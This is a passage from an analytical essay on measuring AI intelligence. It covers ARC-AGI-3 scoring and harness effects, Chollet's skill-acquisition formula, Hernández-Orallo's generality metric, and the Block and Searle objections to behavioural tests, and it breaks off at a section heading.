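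The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed the level, such as the third-best of five. At launch it was the second-best of the ten testers. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the launch baseline made some scores depend too much on luck, because in at least one level an early choice could make the lowest number of actions impossible to achieve, however well the person played afterwards.

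A score of 100% is still well above what most people achieve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A player who takes 1.4 times the baseline number of actions scores only 51% for the level, and one who gives up scores zero.

Two features make RHAE a less direct measure of learning than it appears. To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. It argues that this hardly affects the score, since such a slow agent could get at most about 4% for the level. That is right for the level itself, but the levels come in a fixed order, so a stopped agent never reaches the later ones. An agent that needed six times the baseline on the first level and then matched people on the other four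 would score 94% without the limit and 0 with it. A test of learning should be able to detect a slow start followed by rapid progress.

The other problem is that players may not have been trying to save actions. The testers received $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer actions. The models are prompted to win, but they don't know how the score works and don't see it. Some unnecessary actions, by people or by models, may therefore be poor evidence of how quickly the player learned.

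### From 0.5% to 100%

At first, the leading models all scored below 1% on these games. In March, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%, according to The Decoder. When the foundation published revised scores in April, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%. With scores this low, the ranking depended on details of the scoring.

A much simpler program had done better on an early version. The winner of a 2025 preview competition, from Tufa Labs, used a small neural network that learned by reinforcement which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The foundation describes the program as an informed search that tries as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination. The games and the scoring have changed since, so its score isn't directly comparable with later ones.

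A language model needs some software to play at all. This software, called a harness, passes each screen to the model, carries out the action it chooses and determines what it can remember from earlier turns. ARC Prize now uses two. With its Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns, and condenses the record when it gets too long. The main results on the games reserved for testing commercial models are:

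| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This presumably describes the runs with the Provider Adapter, since an agent that quick on nearly every level would score far more than 62.7%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level.

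In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100%. This is a gain of a tenth of a percentage point over the earlier result with the Provider Adapter harness, but it would be a gain of 37 points with the Standard harness. Either way, the test can show little further improvement, because the score cannot exceed 100% even if an agent needs far fewer actions than people do.

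These are large gains in action efficiency, but not in every kind of efficiency. Astra's run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers earned at most about $21 per game. More reasoning can lower the cost. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored 38.6%, and the run cost $48,000 because Astra took more actions and each one required another call to the model.

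### Whose learning it is

Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games, using different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although those two scores also came from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

ARC Prize had at first wanted to allow only a minimal harness in its official results. It argued that people walk into its testing centre without tools or advice, and that a future general intelligence wouldn't need special help with new tasks either. Its best evidence came from a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed using a few of the public games. This harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but left it at 0% in another. Such a harness contains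 what its designers learned about the games, so part of the score reflects their learning.

OpenAI objected that the official harness was preventing its model from learning. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again every turn from a list of past moves and short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on the two settings it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

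OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and ARC Prize doesn't accept results on the public games as evidence of progress. But the objection fits the formal definition of a policy, which takes the agent's whole history as input. A language model's internal settings stay fixed while it plays, so whatever it learns about a game exists only in the text it carries from one turn to the next, and is lost if that text is deleted. People take the test with their memories intact, and they would also do badly if they forgot each thought after every move.

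Astra's results support this explanation. With the Standard harness, its score rose steadily with reasoning effort, from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at those same settings, with no clear trend. More reasoning apparently helped mainly when the model had to reconstruct what it had already worked out. According to TNW, in the cases Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and were about 3.7 times faster.

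ARC Prize now reports both results, as its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains, which seems right. The Standard figure is better for comparing models, because every model then has the same form of memory. The Provider Adapter figure is a better estimate of how fast the system people actually use can learn. In that case, the agent is the model together with its memory, and there is no more reason to remove the memory than to remove part of the model.

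Memory that works for any task is different from advice about these particular games, though many harnesses fall in between. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. They report 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing the models themselves. ARC Prize hasn't verified these scores. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%.

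Writing down the rules and testing them is a good approach to almost any unfamiliar game, but people thought of it and put it in the harness's instructions to the model. Astra seems to have needed less instruction. ARC Prize observed that it described the games in compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. A method that designers had to build into a harness in July was therefore part of a model's own behaviour by September. ARC Prize had predicted that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models. If so, what counts as the agent's own learning, rather than its designers', will change whenever developers train a model to do what a harness used to do.

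Zeng and colleagues ran one model on every game, reran games that scored below 80% with a stronger model or setting, and kept the higher score. If an agent scores 20% on its first attempt at a game and 90% on its second, recording only the 90% leaves out the actions of the failed attempt, which would count for a player with only one chance.

### Whether pretraining counts as experience

Counting actions from the first move of a game leaves out everything that came before it. A language model has already read trillions of words, which affects what its score shows. Suppose the experimenter goes through its 80 cycles of experiments before the test begins. It then earns 1.0 from the first cycle of the test and has a regret of 0, compared with 64 if one counts from the start of the experiments. It learns nothing during the test because it already knows what to do, yet it gets a perfect score on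 every measure of learning speed.

ARC-AGI-3 uses games that are meant to be unlike anything the model has seen, so that earlier experience can help only in a general way, as it helps people. Keeping the games unfamiliar is difficult. ARC Prize believes that developers' training data came to cover its two earlier tests, which used puzzles on coloured grids. It gives the example of Gemini 3, which used the correct code number for each colour without being told the code. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, leaving it little to learn during the test. ARC Prize says it tries to discount scores obtained this way, but it can't inspect everything that went into a commercial model.

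Genewein and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is between AIXI and a training method, not a finished model. They would judge both by their "average cumulative lifetime score". On this view, a finished language model is already well into its lifetime as a learner, and its score on a new game covers only one late episode.

The lifetime view is more consistent with Υ, which counts an agent's reward from its first interaction. It would also change the ranking of some systems, depending on how many tasks the lifetime includes. A small program that learns a game from nothing in a million steps may need far less experience overall than a language model that solves the same game in fifty actions, because the model's training data also counts. The program would then be the more efficient learner in that game. But if the model can also solve thousands of other games in fifty actions each, while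 the program must start again every time, the training data is spread over all of them and the ranking may reverse.

Turning this into a score is hard, however. A model that predicts text during training doesn't receive the reward that the games later provide, so someone would have to decide how much its early performance counts. Scoring people this way is even harder. A twenty-year-old has been awake for roughly 400 million seconds, but nobody knows how many words of text equal a second of seeing and moving, or how much to add for what evolution had already built in. ARC Prize avoids these questions for both models and people by starting its count at the first move.

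The starting point should therefore depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how quickly a finished system will adapt to a new job should count from its first contact with the job, since the training is already done. Someone comparing methods of learning should count the training too. ARC-AGI-3 directly measures how quickly a finished system adapts. Astra's score shows that a trained system can now learn this kind of game in fewer actions than most people, but not that the method that produced Astra learns more efficiently than a person does.

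Even with equal data, the most general learner may not score highest on a particular test. Genewein and colleagues expect that a specialised method, such as training a large neural network, may outperform AIXI on a given set of benchmarks. AIXI is certain to do better only as the set of tasks approaches the breadth of the set that Υ covers, and a collection of 135 games built around human ideas of objects and space is far narrower.

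## The objection that high reward is not generality

An agent can score highly on total reward or learning speed without being general, and critics give two reasons for this. Its designers may have prepared it for the tasks in the test, so its success doesn't show how it would handle new ones. Or it may do well on average while failing completely at some kinds of task. An agent can have either problem without the other. A program with a stored answer to every question in an exam has no weak subjects but can't answer a new question, while a student who learns everything quickly except languages has only the second problem.

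### Buying skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task, as the designers of Deep Blue did, or by providing unlimited training data.

He illustrates the second method with a table that stores an action for every situation it has met. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar one. With enough recorded situations, the table could play any video game well, but more data about one game would never make it better at anything else. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions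 found ways to beat it reliably.

Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because a strong player must have learned the game and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. This inference fails for a program that engineers built to play chess. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineers and says that the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof.

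He therefore wants tests to use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. Adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't achieve this if the developers know the tasks in advance.

Chollet finds both skill and adaptability in Legg and Hutter's informal definition. Achieving goals requires skill, and doing so in a wide range of environments implies learning tasks not known in advance. But he disagrees with their attempt to put every agent on one absolute scale, and compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and play basketball, but no human body is fit for the surface of Venus. Human minds are specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks, and that for now the only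 sensible range is tasks relevant to people.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it was given. In the training phase of a task, the system meets situations, responds, gets feedback and produces a "skill program", a frozen version of what it has learned. The evaluation phase tests this program in situations that may differ from those in training. Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that produced it.

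If the system only has to reach a sufficient level of skill, its intelligence is

I = Avg [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

The average runs over all the tasks in the scope, and the terms for each task are:

- θ, the level of skill that counts as solving the task
- ω, the value the tester places on reaching that level
- C, a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and p(C), its probability
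- GD, generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution remains to be found by someone who has both the system in its initial state and the shortest program that would have been optimal in training
- P, priors, or how much of the solution the system contains at the start
- E, experience, or how much relevant new information the system receives in training

The sum includes only curricula that lead to sufficient skill, so a system that sometimes fails gets less credit.

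Chollet measures information by program length. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, B the shortest program that would have been optimal in training, Aₜ the system after t steps of training and dₜ the data it receives at that point. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. Then

GD = K(S | B, A₀) / K(S)

P = [K(S) − K(S | A₀)] / K(S)

E = Σ [K(S | Aₜ) − K(S | Aₜ, dₜ)] / K(S)

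Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labelled points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, so one of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero". The next point, −0.1, is true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have succeeded. The short rule left out information that was unnecessary in training but needed later. If the short rule had kept working, the generalisation difficulty would have been zero, and the task would have added nothing to the system's score.

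Legg and Hutter, by contrast, want to reward the use of Occam's razor. The two ideas don't directly conflict, because Occam's razor concerns hypotheses about the environment and Chollet's short programs are rules for responding to it. But a task in which the simplest past behaviour keeps working can add a lot to Υ while adding nothing to Chollet's measure.

### Equal skill from unequal experience

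Suppose that the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, that ω and θ are both 1, and that three systems always solve the task. The quick learner and the slow learner both start with 200 bits of the solution, and the training data contain the other 800. The shortest program that is optimal in training preserves only 300 of those 800 bits, which leaves 500 to find. The slow learner absorbs little at a time and has to receive much of the information repeatedly, so its experience totals 1,800 bits. The prepared system starts with 900 bits and gets the last 100 from the data, and the shortest program that is optimal in training preserves 50 of those.

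| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Prepared system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three systems end up equally skilled, but the slow learner scores half as much as the quick learner because its priors and experience add up to twice as much. The prepared system's priors and experience add up to the same total as the quick learner's, and it scores lower only because so little of the task is new to it. A system that starts with the whole solution scores zero, however skilled it is.

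### What nobody can calculate

Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty all depend on K, so no program can calculate them in general. For most real tasks, nobody knows the shortest solution or the probability of every possible course of training. The tester chooses the remaining terms, which are the scope, the value of each task and the required skill. The formula is therefore as incomputable as Υ and depends at least as much on a choice of weights, although Chollet makes that choice openly.

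He concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, setting one level of skill for all of them, and measuring how much experience each needs to reach it.

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), follows part of this advice. Its 1,000 puzzles have an average of 3.3 examples each, and each example shows a coloured grid and a transformed version of it. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet lists the knowledge that the puzzles assume, such as counting, basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. But the score is the share of puzzles solved, so ARC measures skill while trying to hold priors and experience constant, and gives no figure for efficiency.

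*Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) replaces generalisation difficulty with a quantity that a computer can calculate. It represents solutions as graphs and measures the distance between the best solution to a new task and the nearest solution among the training tasks. This is practical, but the distance between two tasks may depend on the language used to write their solutions. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether measuring or maximising generalisation makes sense at all.

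### Is learning all there is?

Chollet's formula has the odd consequence that knowledge lowers the score. An experienced engineer who masters a new machine in ten minutes could score below a novice who needs a week. Chollet would answer that the engineer is more skilled, not more intelligent. That is consistent, but many people would consider the engineer's ability to build on earlier learning part of intelligence. The formula leaves this ability out because Chollet assumes, for simplicity, that a system starts each task with only its built-in priors. He says one could extend the formula to lifelong learning.

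*Continual-ARC* (2026) makes a related criticism of the ARC tests, which measure how a system acquires a skill within a single episode. It also matters whether an agent that works for weeks keeps the skill and can use it on similar jobs. *Continual-ARC* proposes a long stream of ARC puzzles to test both.

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) argues that intelligence doesn't require learning. Its example is a language model that always answers correctly in some domain, and whose parameters are then fixed so that it can't learn more. Under the paper's definition, the model is still intelligent in that domain, and learning efficiency is a separate dimension. Whether to call the fixed model intelligent depends partly on how the word is defined. But its skill would be useful only while the domain stayed the same, and Chollet's measure concerns what happens when the domain changes.

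*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical worry, that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. This seems right about the original ARC, and it also limits what one can conclude from GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, cites as support for Chollet that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. But the survey measures efficiency by cost, whereas Chollet's formula measures information. He mentions the efficient use of computing power, time and energy separately, as possible additions.

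### Preparing an agent for every environment

A defender of Υ can reply that it already penalises specialists. Nobody can prepare an agent for infinitely many environments one by one, and mastering a single complex environment adds hardly anything to an agent's score.

The reply works against that kind of specialist but not against an agent whose designers prepare it for the simplest environments. On Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's figures, the 16 or so simplest environments have about 95% of the weight. If the designers build in the policy with the highest weighted reward in those 16, AIXI can beat the agent by at most about 0.05, the weight of all the other environments, because no agent can earn more than 1 in any environment. The designers can make this gap as small as they like by including a larger but still finite number of environments.

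An agent doesn't even need a method of reasoning to score highly. Since the total reward in each environment is limited, nearly all of it arrives within some finite number of steps. A long enough table that lists an action for each history would therefore be sufficient, much like Chollet's table for video games. The table might be far too large to build, but under the definition it would get almost the highest possible score.

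Legg and Hutter could accept this result. Their definition measures what an agent can do, regardless of how it acquired that ability, and the table does almost as well as AIXI in the environments that carry the most weight. But the result means that including every computable environment in the measure doesn't guarantee that a high-scoring agent can handle novelty.

### The same average, different generality

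An agent's average reward is weak evidence of which tasks it can do, even if nobody has prepared the agent for them. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues propose measuring generality separately.

The obvious measure of generality, how much an agent's scores vary from task to task, can be misleading. For example, two agents can both average 0.625 over six tasks. One has similar scores in all of them, while the other fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. But the second agent is consistently good at easy questions and fails mainly at hard ones. The first gets every question of one kind wrong, even the easy ones, and this doesn't show in its task scores because questions of that kind are spread over several tasks.

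Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore call an agent fully general if it succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty. Let h be difficulty and ψ(h) the agent's average success on tasks of that difficulty. They define

capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2 ∫ h · ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality: Γ = 1/S

Capability is the area under the curve of an agent's success against task difficulty. Spread is zero if the agent succeeds at every task up to a certain difficulty and at none beyond it. Spread grows as the same amount of success shifts towards harder tasks.

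Suppose that tasks are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10, and that three agents each solve half of them. (The normalised score runs from −1 to 1 and allows comparisons between different scales of difficulty.)

| Tasks solved | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 5, none beyond | 5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
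| None up to difficulty 5, all beyond | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

For the agent that solves the easier half, the integral of h · ψ(h) is 12.5, so S² = 25 − 25 = 0. For the agent that solves half at every difficulty, the integral is 25, so S² = 50 − 25 = 25. The first agent has zero spread and the second has a spread of 5, so someone who knows how difficult a task is can tell whether the first will solve it, but can only guess about the second.

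A measure of generality doesn't replace a measure of capability. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which presents an earlier version of the generality measure, notes that an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and another that is perfect up to difficulty 2 are equally general. The measure also misses some kinds of unevenness. An agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty has a generality of 0.20, whether it fails at random or is perfect at algebra and hopeless at geometry.

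Υ distinguishes some of these profiles because it gives simpler environments more weight than a plain average does. Suppose there are ten environments, with complexities from 1 to 10 bits, and the more complex ones are also harder. An agent that gets full reward in the five simplest scores 0.97, and one that gets full reward in the other five scores 0.03. But an agent that gets half the reward in every environment scores 0.50, and so does one that gets full reward in the 1-bit environment and none elsewhere. The objection therefore applies to Υ too, although the weights change which profiles get similar scores.

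### People, rats and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures to a wide range of existing and new data. These are some of the results:

| Test | Subjects | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
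| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Atari games | Programs and a human reference | 0.83 | −0.17 |

In the mazes, about 13% of people had a normalised generality below zero, meaning they tended to fail more on the easier mazes. In the letter series, two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most people. They could solve some difficult series but failed at simple ones with a different kind of pattern, as one would expect of a specialist.

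In object recognition, people had both the highest capability and the highest generality. People and macaques were right more than 60% of the time on all the easiest images, but none of the neural networks were. In the test of memory for smells, the rats did only slightly better with few smells to remember than with many. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that a rat's memory for smells has a fixed capacity beyond which performance collapses.

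Psychologists have long debated whether general ability matters less among the most able people. If generality fell as capability rose, the numbers in the last column would be clearly negative, but most are not. The very high correlation in object recognition may be partly due to the narrow range of difficulties in that test.

People don't always score higher than programs on this measure of generality. In a test like Insa-Cabrera and colleagues', which compared people with simple Q-learning programs, the programs had similar capability and higher generality. If a tester thought that total reward overstated Q-learning's ability, adding this measure would not correct for that.

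The rows also use different scales of difficulty, so the table doesn't show that orangutans are more general than people. Even on the same data, from 419 programs that classified iris flowers, one measure of difficulty gave a mean generality of 0.75 and a correlation between generality and capability of −0.32, while another gave 0.84 and 0.11. Choosing how to measure difficulty therefore raises much the same problem as choosing how to weight environments.

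### An agent made of specialists

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task, spread evenly over the same range of difficulties. A company builds 500 specialist programs, each perfect at one kind, and a dispatcher that passes each task to the right specialist. If the company picks the 500 kinds at random, the whole agent solves about half the tasks at every difficulty and has a spread of about 5. If it picks the easiest 500, the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. In both cases the agent may be unable to learn anything. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured what their subjects could already do, although they say others could adapt the method to test the ability to learn.

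An agent whose designers put in all the solutions scores close to zero on Chollet's formula. He rejects a similar view of the human mind as a large collection of special-purpose programs, which he associates with Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. People acquire most of their skills after birth, he argues, including many that evolution could not have prepared them for.

Whether an agent made of specialists is general depends on how it responds to a task that none of them covers. If it combines existing specialists or trains a new one, it is learning, and having its skills in separate programs is no reason to call it less general. Genewein and colleagues imagine groups of AI systems that would train a specialist on simulated experience, make as many copies as they need and shut them down afterwards.

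If people have to build the new specialist, whether the system is general depends on whether they count as part of it. Chollet notes that a program and its developer together may be able to handle situations that the program alone cannot. A company that keeps adding specialists may therefore be general even if its product isn't.

### The uneven profiles of current models

Genewein and colleagues say the Legg–Hutter score would rise smoothly as an ideal algorithm got more computing power, but a real system's abilities may be "jagged" compared with a person's. They expect the first human-level AI to be superhuman at many tasks.

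*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies a neural network trained to predict a sequence of boards, a task that requires computing certain sums. The network learned to compute these sums unevenly, which explained some of its failures. Training on an end result can therefore leave gaps in the abilities that the result depends on, which is a problem for anyone who hopes reward alone will produce those abilities.

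People use the word "jagged" to describe several things. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists cases in which AI helps people with some tasks and makes them worse at others, larger models do worse than smaller ones, more reasoning lowers accuracy, or performance collapses as problems get harder. But on Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure, a system whose performance collapses suddenly at one level of difficulty is perfectly general. The collapse is a limit on its capability, and someone who knows about it can plan around it.

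Failures cause more trouble when people can't predict them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable. A lawyer who has to check every answer may save little time even if 95% of the answers are right.

### Measuring breadth separately

Researchers have recently proposed several ways to measure breadth as well as average performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes two. One sets a minimum level of performance that a system must reach across tasks, and the other grades a system by how many different tasks it has mastered. A minimum exposes weaknesses that an average would hide, but the result still depends on which tasks are included.

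*A Definition of AGI* (2025) assesses current systems on a range of human cognitive abilities and finds their profiles highly uneven. It also warns that strengths can disguise weaknesses. For example, a model that looks things up in documents may appear to have a better memory than it does. This matters if the tester wants to understand the model's separate abilities. But if the model will always have the documents, the tester could reasonably count them as part of the agent, as with the harnesses in ARC-AGI-3.

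*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes how scores for separate abilities are combined. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 count the same as two scores of 0.5. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, gives 0.3 for the uneven pair and 0.5 for the even one. The harmonic mean is stricter and gives the uneven pair 0.18. The paper combines results over a range of such averages. GPT-5 scores 58% by the ordinary average and 24% by this method.

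How heavily to penalise a weakness depends on how far one ability can substitute for another, which varies with the job, so the lower figure isn't simply more accurate than the higher one. The strictest averages can also give absurd results. If vision is one of the abilities, the geometric mean gives a blind person a score of zero, however capable they are at everything else.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose evaluating generality instead of trying to measure intelligence. They point out that the models with the best scores on ARC tests aren't always the ones people prefer to use. They also argue that two models with the same average score aren't equivalent if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest.

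This is a good argument for reporting the whole curve, but the paper's definitions don't capture it. The paper first defines generality as average performance, which can't distinguish those two models. It then gives a formula based on Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure, but this formula calculates spread around the average difficulty of the tasks a model solves, so a model that solves only the harder half of the tasks gets the same generality as one that solves only the easier half. The original measure puts them at opposite ends of the scale.

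## The objection that high reward is not understanding

Universal intelligence depends only on what an agent does. Many people doubt that this is enough, because an agent might do everything right without understanding any of it. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle turned this doubt into arguments against the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if human judges can't tell it from a person in a typed conversation. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that these arguments apply to any test based only on outward behaviour, including their own measure, Υ.

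### Block's table

Block's argument, from 1981, goes roughly as follows:

1. A conversation of limited length can go only a finite number of ways.
2. A machine could therefore store a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation.
3. Such a machine would pass the Turing test.
4. It would do nothing except look up replies, which requires no intelligence.
5. So behaving intelligently doesn't make a machine intelligent.

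One could make a similar table for any environment, but it would soon become enormous. If an agent gets one of ten possible observations at each step, with the reward counted as part of the observation, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps, and the table needs an action for each. The agent's actions don't add to the count, because the table fixes them. At one byte per entry, the table would take up 100 million terabytes. A table for conversation would be far larger, because a judge can type 1,000 characters from a set of 30 in about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ ways. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

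Nobody could build such a machine, but Block's argument only requires that it be possible in principle, which Legg and Hutter grant. The dispute is therefore about step 4. Most people find that step convincing, and the intelligence of whoever filled in the table can explain the machine's good replies, much as Chollet credits a chess program's skill to its engineers.

David Dowe has suggested that the test also require a machine to have a compressed representation of its subject. In the Two Coins Game, 20 rounds can produce about 3.5 billion sequences of results. The one-line rule "guess whatever has come up most often" gives an answer for every sequence. It would pass Dowe's test, while a table listing the same answers separately would fail. This matches the common feeling that the rule captures something about the game that the table doesn't. But the test would no longer be purely behavioural,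 because the tester would have to examine how the machine stores its knowledge.

### The Chinese room

Searle's argument, from 1980, concerns a person who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person compares the shapes of the characters with those in the rulebook, follows the instructions, and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argues that:

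- The person carries out the whole program without understanding any Chinese.
- A computer running the same program would have nothing relevant that the person lacks.
- So running a program isn't enough to understand Chinese, however good the answers are.

Appealing to compression doesn't answer the objection, because the rulebook can be as compact and ingenious as one likes. A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and would still not understand a word of Chinese. People's intuitions differ, and no experiment on the room's answers could settle the matter, because both sides already agree on what the answers would be.

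Searle's Chinese room argument counts against Υ only with the added premise that intelligence requires understanding. Someone could accept everything Searle says about meaning and still call the room intelligent.

### If understanding makes a difference

Legg and Hutter describe their approach as "unabashedly functional". They reply to Block that an agent with a very high Υ can solve a huge range of problems, and they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Against Searle, they argue that if understanding improves performance in some well-defined situation, Υ includes that situation and so partly measures understanding. If understanding never makes a measurable difference, they say, it has no practical importance, and they doubt that anyone could even define it. They treat consciousness, emotion and free will in the same way, though they don't deny that these exist.

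Legg and Hutter are right that understanding has no practical importance for their stated goal of building powerful and flexible machines, but it could still be part of intelligence. A critic could accept their whole reply and conclude that Υ measures an agent's usefulness rather than its intelligence. This would do little damage to their position, since they consider the measure meaningful whether or not it is called a measure of intelligence.

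The critic would still have to say what understanding is. R. R. Gudwin, whose definition of intelligence is otherwise close to Legg and Hutter's, thinks one must look at a system's internal structures and processes. But people would then have to agree which structures count as intelligent in a rat, a person and a program. Chen points out that scientists have no settled definition of understanding either, so using the word to define intelligence replaces one unclear term with another.

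The other half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Υ includes every computable situation in which understanding helps, but it gives the complex ones almost no weight, and a large enough lookup table can score almost as high as AIXI. So an agent with no understanding can avoid a noticeably lower score, even though the measure can register the effects of understanding.

Understanding also matters more for testing intelligence than for defining it. The definition already covers every environment, so it doesn't require predicting success in new ones, but a tester sees only a sample. If a learner and a lookup table get the same score in 100 environments, the tester needs to know how each did it to predict which will succeed in the next.

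### Luck in the banknote game

In Legg and Hutter's banknote game, a player who says yes in round 13 is shot, while a dim player who says no survives. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew. They seem to concede that intelligence lies in the reasoning rather than in the success.

They avoid the concession by averaging. The value V is an expected reward, so it evens out chance events within an environment, and the sum over environments evens out the bad luck of being in an unusual one. Suppose the reward is the share of the twenty notes that a player collects. (Rewards can't be negative, so being shot costs only the notes still on the table.) Two players say yes in every other round but differ in round 13, and there are three versions of the game:

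| Version | Yes in round 13 | No in round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets shot | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Yes is fatal in round 13 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| No is fatal in round 13 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The two versions with a gun have programs of about the same length, so they have about the same weight. Saying yes earns 1.60 in those two together and saying no earns 1.55. The version without a gun is simpler, so it has more weight, and saying yes earns more there too. The player who says no does better in Legg and Hutter's version but loses that advantage in the other versions.

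The result depends on the weights. Without the version where "no" is fatal, saying "no" would be the better policy if the version where "yes" is fatal had more than a seventh of the harmless version's weight. That would happen if adding the gun took two bits or fewer. Describing a gun and the number 13 presumably takes more than two bits on any ordinary reference machine, but someone could design a machine on which two would be enough.

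Averaging also exposes a player who says yes out of habit, because that player will keep saying yes in games where only no is rewarded. It can't expose a table that contains the right answer for each history in every game. "Given what the player knew" means "given the player's history", which an observer can check without looking inside the player. So the banknote game is consistent with Legg and Hutter's functional view. Averaging distinguishes reliable agents from lucky ones, but it doesn't answer Block and Searle's concern about agents that are reliable without understanding.

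### Whether computation counts

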